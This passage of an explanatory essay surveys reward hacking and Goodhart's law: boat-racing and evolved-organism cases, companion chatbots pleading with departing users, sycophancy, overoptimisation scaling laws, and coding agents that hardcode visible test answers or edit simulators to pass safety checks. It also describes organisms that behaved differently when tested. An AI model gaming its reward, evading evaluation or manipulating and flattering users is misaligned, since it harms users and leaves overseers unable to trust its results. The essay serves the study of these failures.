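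Reward hacking means scoring highly on the stated reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In a classic example from 2016, the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever actions lead to more reward. Most people would say that the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes how the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. The strategy was foreseeable with little effort, since anybody who had timed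 the targets could have estimated how many points circling would earn, but OpenAI did not foresee it.

A learned goal that fails in new conditions is harder to spot, because the reward may be sound. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which small neural networks had to learn, within their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers reshuffled the edible objects every generation so that networks could not inherit the answer. Some high-scoring networks ignored almost everything they sensed. The researchers had always presented food and poison in turn, and these networks alternated between eating and refusing. In effect, they had learned the goal "eat every other item", which matched "eat food" until the researchers randomised the order. The boat's circling, by contrast, would have kept earning points as long as the game stayed the same.

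Some discovered strategies are welcome inventions. A team testing a distributed computing system got back a solution to a logic problem that seemed to have too few rules to be correct. The team assumed that the program had exploited an error in the scoring, but the solution was correct in every possible case. It relied on the order in which the system evaluated the rules as well as on the rules themselves. In another experiment, a team searched for the fastest walk for a simulated six-legged robot at every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the robot couldn't walk without its feet touching the ground, but the search found a way for it to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows.

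Which group a behaviour belongs to depends on what people want it for. In another of the stories, digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. They could not sense where the trail ended, so the experimenters expected every one to overshoot by a step. But one organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. This is an elegant solution for that trail, but on a trail of a different length the same organism would presumably stop in the wrong place.

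The people involved also have different purposes. An easy win that keeps player A playing at player B's expense is what the company asked for, so for the company it is not reward hacking, even if B objects. A strategy can serve the business objective and still harm customers. It can also raise the proxy while harming both customers and the business objective, as worse search results would have done at Bing if the team had judged them by revenue alone.

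The collection also includes an example of a design that people adopted. In the 1990s the computer scientist Peter Bentley wanted a program to invent a table, after professional designers had told him this was impossible. He scored designs on criteria such as having a flat top, standing up under a load and being light enough to carry. The program produced several working designs, including one with a flat base and a weight inside it. Someone built one of the tables, and it remained in use for nearly two decades.

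### Four tests for a real case

In a laboratory, the researchers know what they asked for and can read the code. With a commercial product, an investigator usually has to infer the origin of a behaviour from traces. Four tests help:

1. Is the behaviour written in the code, the prompt or the specification? (A prompt is the written instruction that a company gives a language model.)
2. Does the behaviour vanish when the objective changes and nothing else does?
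3. Did anyone predict it in writing?
4. Did people keep it after they noticed it?

A written rule is the best evidence that a behaviour was designed. If the code reads "after two defeats, assign a weaker opponent", the only remaining question about the behaviour's origin is whether an optimiser wrote that line. The absence of a rule is weaker evidence that nobody designed the behaviour, because people can also specify behaviour outside the code, for example in guidelines for the workers who rate a chatbot's answers or by picking training examples that show it. A prompt can also name a goal and leave the means open, as when someone tells a language model to maximise profit and it misleads a customer. Outsiders can rarely read any of this material.

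Changing the objective while keeping everything else fixed tests whether the objective produced the behaviour. In the four-player example, if a studio replaces predicted churn with fairness and reruns the algorithm, A meets C and the easy win disappears. Everything else has to stay fixed because companies often rewrite a product when they change its target, and designed features then disappear along with discovered ones. A behaviour that survives the change wasn't necessarily designed either, since a language model can keep a habit from the text it learned from, whatever its later objective.

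Changing the objective can also produce a behaviour similar to the old one. Lehman and colleagues describe how the researcher Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground. This removed the towers' advantage, but some runs produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked off and toppled head first so that its foot swung into the air. It scored nearly ten times better than the genuine jumpers. An investigator who checked only whether the towers had gone would have concluded that the new score had solved the problem.

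Behaviour that disappears during an audit may still occur in ordinary use. In an example from the same collection, Charles Ofria studied programs that copy themselves and wanted to prevent mutations from making them copy faster. After each mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a time and then rose. He had used the same inputs in every test, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when those inputs appeared. After he randomised the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the task that speeds up copying, so some passed the test and then copied faster outside it. Ofria succeeded by tracking copying rates in the real environment.

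A dated prediction is strong evidence that a behaviour was foreseen, but a foreseen behaviour may have been either designed or discovered. Chen and colleagues wrote that their method would depart from fair matches, so the departure was foreseen, although the particular strategy was discovered. An internal memo predicting a behaviour shows that the company foresaw it, whereas a warning from an outside researcher shows only that somebody could have. The lack of a written prediction is weak evidence that nobody foresaw the behaviour, since staff who expect an awkward result have reasons not to write it down. Recollection is weaker evidence still. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. This bias can make an investigator too hard on engineers who were surprised.

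A company adopts a behaviour when it keeps it after noticing it. Showing this requires evidence that people saw the behaviour, understood it and then had a real chance to remove it. A manager who sees only that version B raised retention has not noticed the behaviour that raised it. Removing a behaviour does not show that it was unintended, because a company may withdraw a feature it designed once newspapers write about it. Nor does adoption show where a behaviour came from, and companies have reasons to claim a lucky discovery as their own design or to pass off a design as an accident of the algorithm. Merton warned that people readily invent a purpose after the event, and gave the example of a thrown rider who claims to have been dismounting.

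### Two cases that the tests partly settle

In the matchmaking method that Chen and colleagues published in 2017, the formula has no rule for losing streaks, and the easy wins depend on the objective. The paper predicted unequal matches in general terms. The method's known tests were simulations, so there was no live behaviour to keep or remove.

Whether a behaviour was designed or discovered is harder to establish for a live game. Respawn's denials address what its matchmaker was designed to do, but the behaviour could still have arisen indirectly, because the studio chooses between matchmakers by long-term retention. An investigator would need the match records and a record of which versions the studio tried and dropped.

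Suppose a subscription company tests forty versions of its cancellation page and keeps the one with the fewest cancellations. The winner has a large button marked "Keep my benefits" and a pale link for leaving, which many people overlook. This is a dark pattern, an interface that misleads or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make. If a designer drew that page, the behaviour is designed, and the A/B test only measured how well it worked. If software generated the forty versions by mixing colours, sizes and wordings, nobody specified the winner, so it is a discovered strategy. It becomes an adopted strategy when someone understands why the page works and leaves it up.

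Changing the objective would not show whether the behaviour was designed, foreseen or discovered. If the company counted how many customers said a month later that they had meant to stay, the page would lose the test whether a person or a program had drawn it. The useful evidence is in the design file and the discussion of the test result.

Generative tools make it harder to tell whether a deceptive design was intended, because a person can now request a page without specifying its details. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which ChatGPT added unrequested deceptive elements to web designs, including layouts that play on the fear of missing out. Definitions of dark patterns have traditionally required a designer who misleads people on purpose. For the language models behind chatbots, Shi and colleagues drop that requirement and count manipulative behaviour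 "whether intentional or emergent", since outsiders often cannot tell which it is. "Emergent" here means that nobody designed the behaviour. Their definition suits the protection of users, who feel the same effect either way, but it does not settle whether a given behaviour was designed.

### Chatbots that plead with users who say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support, and most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp studied what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether users say goodbye at all. In records from three sources, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share passed 50% among the longest conversations.

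The researchers then audited six widely used apps, collecting from each one 200 replies to farewells. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the user's side of each short conversation. After four exchanges the researchers sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Two people sorted the replies by hand. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but the users were simulated.

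The share of manipulative replies was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such farewell from an invented app and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows the results of both experiments.

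| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
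| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

(Some replies used more than one tactic, and a further 3.2% simply ignored the farewell.)

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The hint of something more to say drew about 16 times as many messages as the neutral reply, though from a very low base, and kept people 82 seconds longer. The published "14×" seems to be only the increase. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained much of the extra typing in response to the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen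 minutes of conversation.

These experiments show that the replies prolong conversations, but not why the apps produce them, which De Freitas and colleagues list as an open question. The cause might be optimisation, the developers' prompts or a side effect of fine-tuning (further training that adapts a general model to a particular product), and the designers may not know how common the replies are.

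Outsiders cannot audit the companies' prompts and training methods, so they cannot check them for a written rule. The apps might also follow a rule that no employee wrote. Character.ai offers millions of characters created by its users, who can specify a jealous boyfriend if they want one. At three of the apps, the researchers chose at random from the popular characters on display. If possessive characters attract more conversation, a popularity ranking will favour them, and the company will have selected for pleading without anyone deciding to.

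De Freitas and colleagues read the clean result at Flourish as a sign that design intent shapes behaviour. The result is suggestive, but comparing different apps is weaker evidence than comparing versions of the same app with different objectives. Flourish has a different purpose and legal form (it is a public benefit corporation), and it has no premium extras to sell. Any of these differences, or the underlying language model, could have affected the result. The evidence also did not include internal forecasts, if any exist.

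The mix of tactics is one piece of evidence available without inside access to the companies. If they had optimised hard for time spent after a goodbye, the most effective reply should be the most common. In the audit, the most effective tactic, hinting that there was more to say, made up only 15.5% of the manipulative replies, while "You're leaving already?", one of the weakest, made up 34.2%. Pleading was weaker still and made people much more inclined to quit the app, yet it accounted for about a fifth. A strong optimiser or a careful designer probably wouldn't choose that mixture. It looks more like imitation of the clinging lovers and friends in the text language models learn from. This inference is tentative, because paid participants talking to an unfamiliar chatbot may react differently from people attached to a companion, and because the companies may optimise for something else,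 such as subscriptions.

Outsiders can at least watch for adoption from now on, because companies have had a public description of the behaviour that names their products since August 2025. Anyone can repeat the audit, and if the replies persist, ignorance becomes a less convincing explanation.

### How users explain flattery

Users of general chatbots ask the same question about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with people and flatter them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum from July to December 2025. They searched with 73 keywords because many people describe the behaviour without knowing the term, then read the results closely and sorted them into themes.

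Some users treated sycophancy as a by-product of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. If raters prefer agreement, the model learns to agree, even though nobody asked for it. Other users saw it as a business decision to keep people engaged and subscribed, and compared it with the design of social networks. A smaller group blamed users themselves for rewarding flattery or asking leading questions. The group that named training made up about 0.05% of the discussion by a rough word count.

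Noshin and colleagues studied users' beliefs, so their results are not evidence about the cause of the flattery. Some of the users did offer evidence, however. One quoted what they said were OpenAI's system instructions for an earlier model, which told it to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI specified a friendly manner but not flattery. The flattery may have followed from that instruction, in which case it was neither wholly designed nor wholly discovered.

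In interviews, Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, and asked who was responsible for the manipulation. Participants named the company, the model or the user, and often said responsibility was shared or unclear.

Sycophancy can start as a by-product of training and later become a business decision. Training on people's ratings could produce a flattering model that nobody planned, and a company could then notice that people return to it more often and decide to leave it unchanged. Sycophancy would then be an adopted strategy, and the decisive evidence would be the dates on which staff learned of the flattery and of its effect on return visits.

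## Optimisation pressure and what it does to a proxy

The case against hard optimisation in the companion apps assumes that a stronger search would have found the most effective replies to a goodbye. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search selects for a high score. More pressure lets an optimiser find strategies that a weaker one would miss, including ones that raise the proxy but damage the business objective.

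### Measuring the pressure

The simplest way to measure optimisation pressure is to count the candidates. An optimiser that compares N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score applies log2 N bits of pressure, where one bit is a choice between two. Picking the best of 4 applies 2 bits, and picking the best of 1,000 applies about 10. The company that kept the best of forty cancellation pages applied about 5.3 bits. Pressure also adds up over successive choices. A company that runs ten A/B tests in a row, each on a different feature, picks one of 1,024 combinations, so it can apply 10 bits without any learning algorithm.

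The number of candidates is a misleading measure of optimisation pressure when the candidates hardly differ in what matters. Choosing one of the 10^78 ways to pair 100 players at Electronic Arts would count as about 260 bits of optimisation, but in simulation the choice of opponent made little difference to how many people kept playing.

Researchers who train language models usually measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

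distance = sum over all outputs x of P(x) × log[P(x) / Q(x)]

Q(x) is the probability that the starting policy produces the output x, and P(x) is the probability that the optimised policy does. The distance is zero if optimisation changed nothing, and it grows as the policy shifts towards outputs it seldom produced before. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Choosing the best of N outputs moves a policy by log N − (N − 1)/N nats, which is 0.64 for the best of 4 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

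This distance is useful for comparing runs of one method but not for comparing methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared two ways of optimising language models, picking the best of n answers and reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning used far more distance to achieve a similar gain. Training can change a policy in ways unrelated to the reward, and those changes add distance too. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little distance.

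The number of training steps is easy to record, but it means little unless everything else stays fixed. Across 325 runs in *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on programming tasks with known loopholes. Even when runs started from the same model, the step at which cheating took over depended on the learning rate, the number of attempts per task and the order of the tasks.

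### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people put pressure on it in order to control something. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four variants, which both *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarise. A studio that wants players to stay for years could run into all of them:

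- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so selecting on the proxy also selects for luck. The studio compares forty matchmakers and releases the one with the highest day-30 retention. Part of its lead was chance, and retention after the release is lower than in the test.
- Extremal: the proxy and the goal move together over the usual range but not beyond it. People who play three matches an evening stay longer than people who play one, so the studio pushes for ten. Its records contain few people who ever played ten, and the players burn out.
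- Causal: the proxy and the goal move together only because something else drives both. Keen players join clans, and keen players also stay for years. The studio puts every newcomer in a clan, and the newcomers leave as fast as before.
- Adversarial: somebody else exploits the proxy. The studio pays advertisers for each recruit who is active on day 30, and one of them supplies automated accounts that log in on day 30.

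*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional variant as the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy a proxy is can discount it. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because the optimiser leaves the range in which anyone has checked the proxy, and its behaviour may change sharply with little warning.

### Picking the best of N

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that

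proxy = true value + error

and that the true value and the error are independent, each following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Their variances add, so the proxy has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

On average, the highest of four draws from a bell curve lies 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy's standard deviation is 1.41, so the top-scoring of four candidates has an average proxy score of 1.03 × 1.41, or 1.46. Half of the proxy's variance comes from the true value, so the winner's expected true value is half its score, or 0.73. With 1,000 candidates, the highest draw lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, which gives the winner an average proxy score of 4.58 and an expected true value of 2.29.

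Gao and colleagues prove the general rule for normal distributions. When both parts have a mean of zero, it is:

expected true value = proxy score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

If the error had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the true value would average only a tenth of the score. The best of 1,000 would score 10.25 and have a true value of about 1.03.

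In this model, selecting from more candidates always helps. Going from 4 candidates to 1,000 more than triples the true value of the winner. The gap between the score and the true value also widens, but this does harm only if the company treats the score as the true value. The company can get an unbiased estimate by testing the winner again, because the errors in the second test are independent of the first and average zero.

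### Errors with heavy tails

The reassuring result depends on the shape of the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

Suppose the errors are as before, except that one candidate in 1,000 also has a fault, such as logging software that counts some events many times. The fault adds between 100 and 1,000 points to the score, with every amount equally likely, and is unrelated to the true value.

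| Candidates compared | Winner's proxy, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's proxy, rare faults | Winner's true value, rare faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 7.6 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 56 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 396 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 910 | 0.00 |

With ten candidates, a fault seldom turns up. The true value peaks at about 1.6, with roughly 150 candidates. With 1,000 there is a 63% chance that at least one has a fault, and a faulty candidate always wins. With 10,000, the winner is almost always the candidate with the largest fault, so it is worth no more than one picked at random. (These faults have a ceiling, so the error is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense. With vastly more candidates, many would have nearly the largest possible fault, and true value would begin to count again.)

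*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of this result. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the proxy threshold eventually brings the average true value of the candidates that pass back to the average for unselected candidates. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the candidates that pass grows without limit instead. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation eventually gives no improvement in true value, not that it does damage.

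A common safeguard is to penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, because a policy can behave as before almost all the time and occasionally produce an extreme output. Suppose the starting policy produces an output that scores 10,000 once in every 10,000 attempts. Raising that rate to once in 100 adds 99 points to the average score but moves the policy by only about 0.04 nats of KL divergence. For comparison, picking the better of two outputs moves it by 0.19 nats.

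Kwa and colleagues tested whether real proxies behave this way by examining two reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people will prefer. They scored tens of thousands of texts and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores looked roughly normal in most of the tests, and one test was ambiguous. The high-scoring texts from the search were so improbable that using the best of them 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the language model's usual output, for a gain of about 0.02 in reward. This suggests light-tailed errors, though only for two models. Business proxies such as money spent or hours played may have heavier tails, since a few accounts can spend or play far more than all the others.

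Optimising a proxy can also harm the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation remains useful.

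### Curves that rise and then fall

A proxy can become harmful without giving any answer an extremely high score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question. Two have a 49% chance each, and people would find them acceptable at rates of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a 2% chance and an acceptability of only 0.4, but the reward model overvalues its superficial appeal. The proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores slightly higher than the best. The proxy is still positively correlated with acceptability under the starting policy, because the worst answer is rare.

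Training shifts the probabilities according to this rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(pressure × reward)

The table works the example through at increasing levels of pressure.

| Pressure | Chance of the bad answer | Average proxy reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 6% | 0.617 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
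| 500 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Moderate pressure mostly moves probability from the mediocre answer to the good one. Once the mediocre answer is gone, the proxy reward can rise only if probability moves from the good answer to the bad one. The last 0.023 gain in proxy reward removes more than half of the acceptability. A company that tracked only the proxy would see steady but slowing progress throughout.

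Gao and colleagues measured curves of this kind. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human raters and called its scores the gold reward. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold reward, which rose and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL distance, these formulas fitted the results:

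- best of n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With best-of-n selection, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They attribute the shortfall in α to regressional error and most of β to extremal error. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Proxies with more parameters had a smaller β. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than chance.

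*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted the curves for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models and asked how much pressure a given amount of data can support. In a simplified model they proved that

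gain in true value ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true values, K the distance in nats, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Either the distance or the data sets the limit. Once K passes roughly log(pM), more pressure risks over-optimising the proxy for no possible gain.

In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the amount of data, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. This formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm did about as well. Both studies use a model in place of people, so neither captures the mistakes people make about what they want.

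### Changes in the kind of behaviour

Gradual change gives a company time to notice the problem, but some systems change abruptly. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied this in 2022. According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), Pan's team built proxy rewards for several environments, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The team varied the agent's size, the resolution of its actions, the noise in its observations and its training time. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. At certain thresholds the agent switched to qualitatively different behaviour, and the true reward dropped sharply.

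Optimising a proxy can also make current language models worse at the intended task, though this depends heavily on circumstances. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model whose reward included points for searching a lot, giving citations and following a format. By step 1,000 the model searched heavily and formatted its answers well, and its training score was about 0.50, but its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum output length did not help, which suggested that the structure of the reward was the cause.

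Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit a loophole. A model that cheated more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset than one that rarely cheated. Onset also varied between repeated runs of the same training setup. It came earlier when the model made more attempts per task, and when tasks were arranged from easy to hard. Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict onset from a few smaller runs and used it to reorder the same tasks. With the new order, training ran 96.6% longer before onset.

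In *Countdown-Code* (2026), most off-the-shelf models did not learn to exploit a flawed reward and still benefited from training on it. After fine-tuning on data that contained examples of cheating, most of the models learned the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached exploit rates between 80% and 90% during training. Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero even after this fine-tuning. The same pressure on the same proxy therefore produced very different results, depending on the model's earlier training data.

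Other work suggests that the change happens in stages. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models got better at judging whether their code was correct, then at predicting whether it would pass the tests, and then at reasoning about exploits, all before they hacked frequently. When the researchers blocked some loopholes, the models switched to the remaining ones. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shortcuts involving tone and wording tended to appear early in training, and self-praise later. A short trial may therefore miss some shortcuts.

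A comparison of two related DeepSeek models suggests that training is a cause of cheating. DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples after its initial training, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. In a benchmark that gives models tools and opportunities to cheat, V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a difference in the same direction for every vendor that offers both kinds of model, but the models differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats the DeepSeek result as suggestive and does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models.

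### Whether a proxy can be hacked at all

Skalse and colleagues asked which proxies are safe under any amount of optimisation. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is still incomplete, but it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms.

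The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can choose its actions at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally.

Suppose that an agent can choose a policy at random once and then stick to it, and that the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders. The two rewards then share a best policy and a worst policy, which the agent can mix in any proportion. Suppose also that some other policy scores the same as a mixture with a 60% chance of the best policy under the proxy, but the same as a 40% mixture under the true reward. A 50% mixture is then worse than this policy under the proxy and better under the true reward, which contradicts the assumption about rankings. The two percentages must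 therefore match for every policy, so the two rewards produce the same ranking.

If the list of policies is finite, an imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists. A studio choosing between three approved matchmakers can therefore have an imperfect proxy that never ranks them wrongly. The studio loses that guarantee if it lets an algorithm set the probability of every pairing.

Under this strict definition, one misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever come near them. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and they leave the probability of hacking to be estimated by experiment.

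Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider how the strength of the optimiser affects results. They model a designer who rewards an agent for outcomes but can communicate only a limited amount about which outcomes are good. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that knows nothing, because of its competence. They also prove that, for any amount of information, some proxy combined with a limited level of pressure does better than no optimisation, a result they call Goldilocks' law. The main theorem makes the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, though the researchers argue that allowing similar outcomes to share a value would not remove the problem.

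### What matters besides strength

An optimiser can use only the actions available to it. The Electronic Arts algorithm could only pair people who were waiting, so each easy win it arranged meant a hard match for somebody else. Computer-controlled opponents would remove that limit. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an older commentary, argues that having more actions gives an optimiser more chances to find a harmful one. It adds that fast feedback matters too. A robot can learn only as fast as it can physically move, while software that acts on other software can try again almost at once.

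Longer tasks leave more room for a mismatch between the proxy and the goal. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming projects, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test. The gap between visible and hidden results widened with project size, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. Instead of building a working compiler, one agent stored the answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table.

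Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but an agent that honestly tried to combine the features and failed would also produce a gap. Project size explained only about a fifth of the variation. A longer horizon does not always make a difference either, as in the Lichess calculations, where planning beyond the next round of matches improved engagement very little.

A system that can influence the source of its feedback can raise its score without doing the task. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that fooled the model scoring it by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. It could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edit the simulator so that it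 still passes the tests. When customers' behaviour is the feedback, as in a content feed, the system may be able to raise its score by changing customers' preferences.

A strategy that is harmless on its own can become harmful when others are optimising too. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes "accidental steering", in which several parties together push a system into a state that none would have reached alone. Suppose ten apps each find that one more notification a day raises retention. Each test is correct, but the extra notifications together may lead people to turn notifications off. An opponent can also plan around an optimiser whose rules it knows. Manheim's example is Enron, an energy company that timed maintenance to manipulate prices in an electricity market run by a known algorithm. Sellers whose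 pricing software learns from rivals' prices interact in a similar way.

### Strong optimisation without harm

A strongly optimised system can remain reliable when its reward matches its intended goal. In poker, as Manheim notes, programs have essentially solved two-player limit Texas Hold'em and have played the no-limit version at a superhuman level. Their moves may surprise human players, but the reward is the chips won, which is also the aim of the game, so extra search has no gap between reward and aim to exploit.

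With an imperfect proxy, a larger policy does not always widen the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical.

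In *SpecBench*, the more capable models had smaller gaps, which seems to contradict the 2022 experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues gave their agents a written specification as well as the tests, so a more capable agent could use its ability to build what the specification required. An agent that learns only from a faulty reward can use extra ability only to raise that reward.

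The gap did not close when Zhao and colleagues let the same agents keep revising their code. In several settings the worst cases became worse, because the extra attempts gave agents more chances to find code that passed only the visible tests. A company can increase optimisation by switching to a more capable model or by having its present model make more attempts, but on this evidence only the switch can be expected to narrow the gap.

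## Ranking content, and whether the ranker changes the viewer

Each time someone opens a social media app, software compares hundreds of posts and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. This ranker can raise engagement by finding posts that already appeal to the viewer, or by changing the viewer so that the available posts appeal more. There is good evidence that rankers do the first, sometimes with results their builders disliked, but it is much less certain that any ranker in use has learned to change its viewers.

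### How a feed picks its posts

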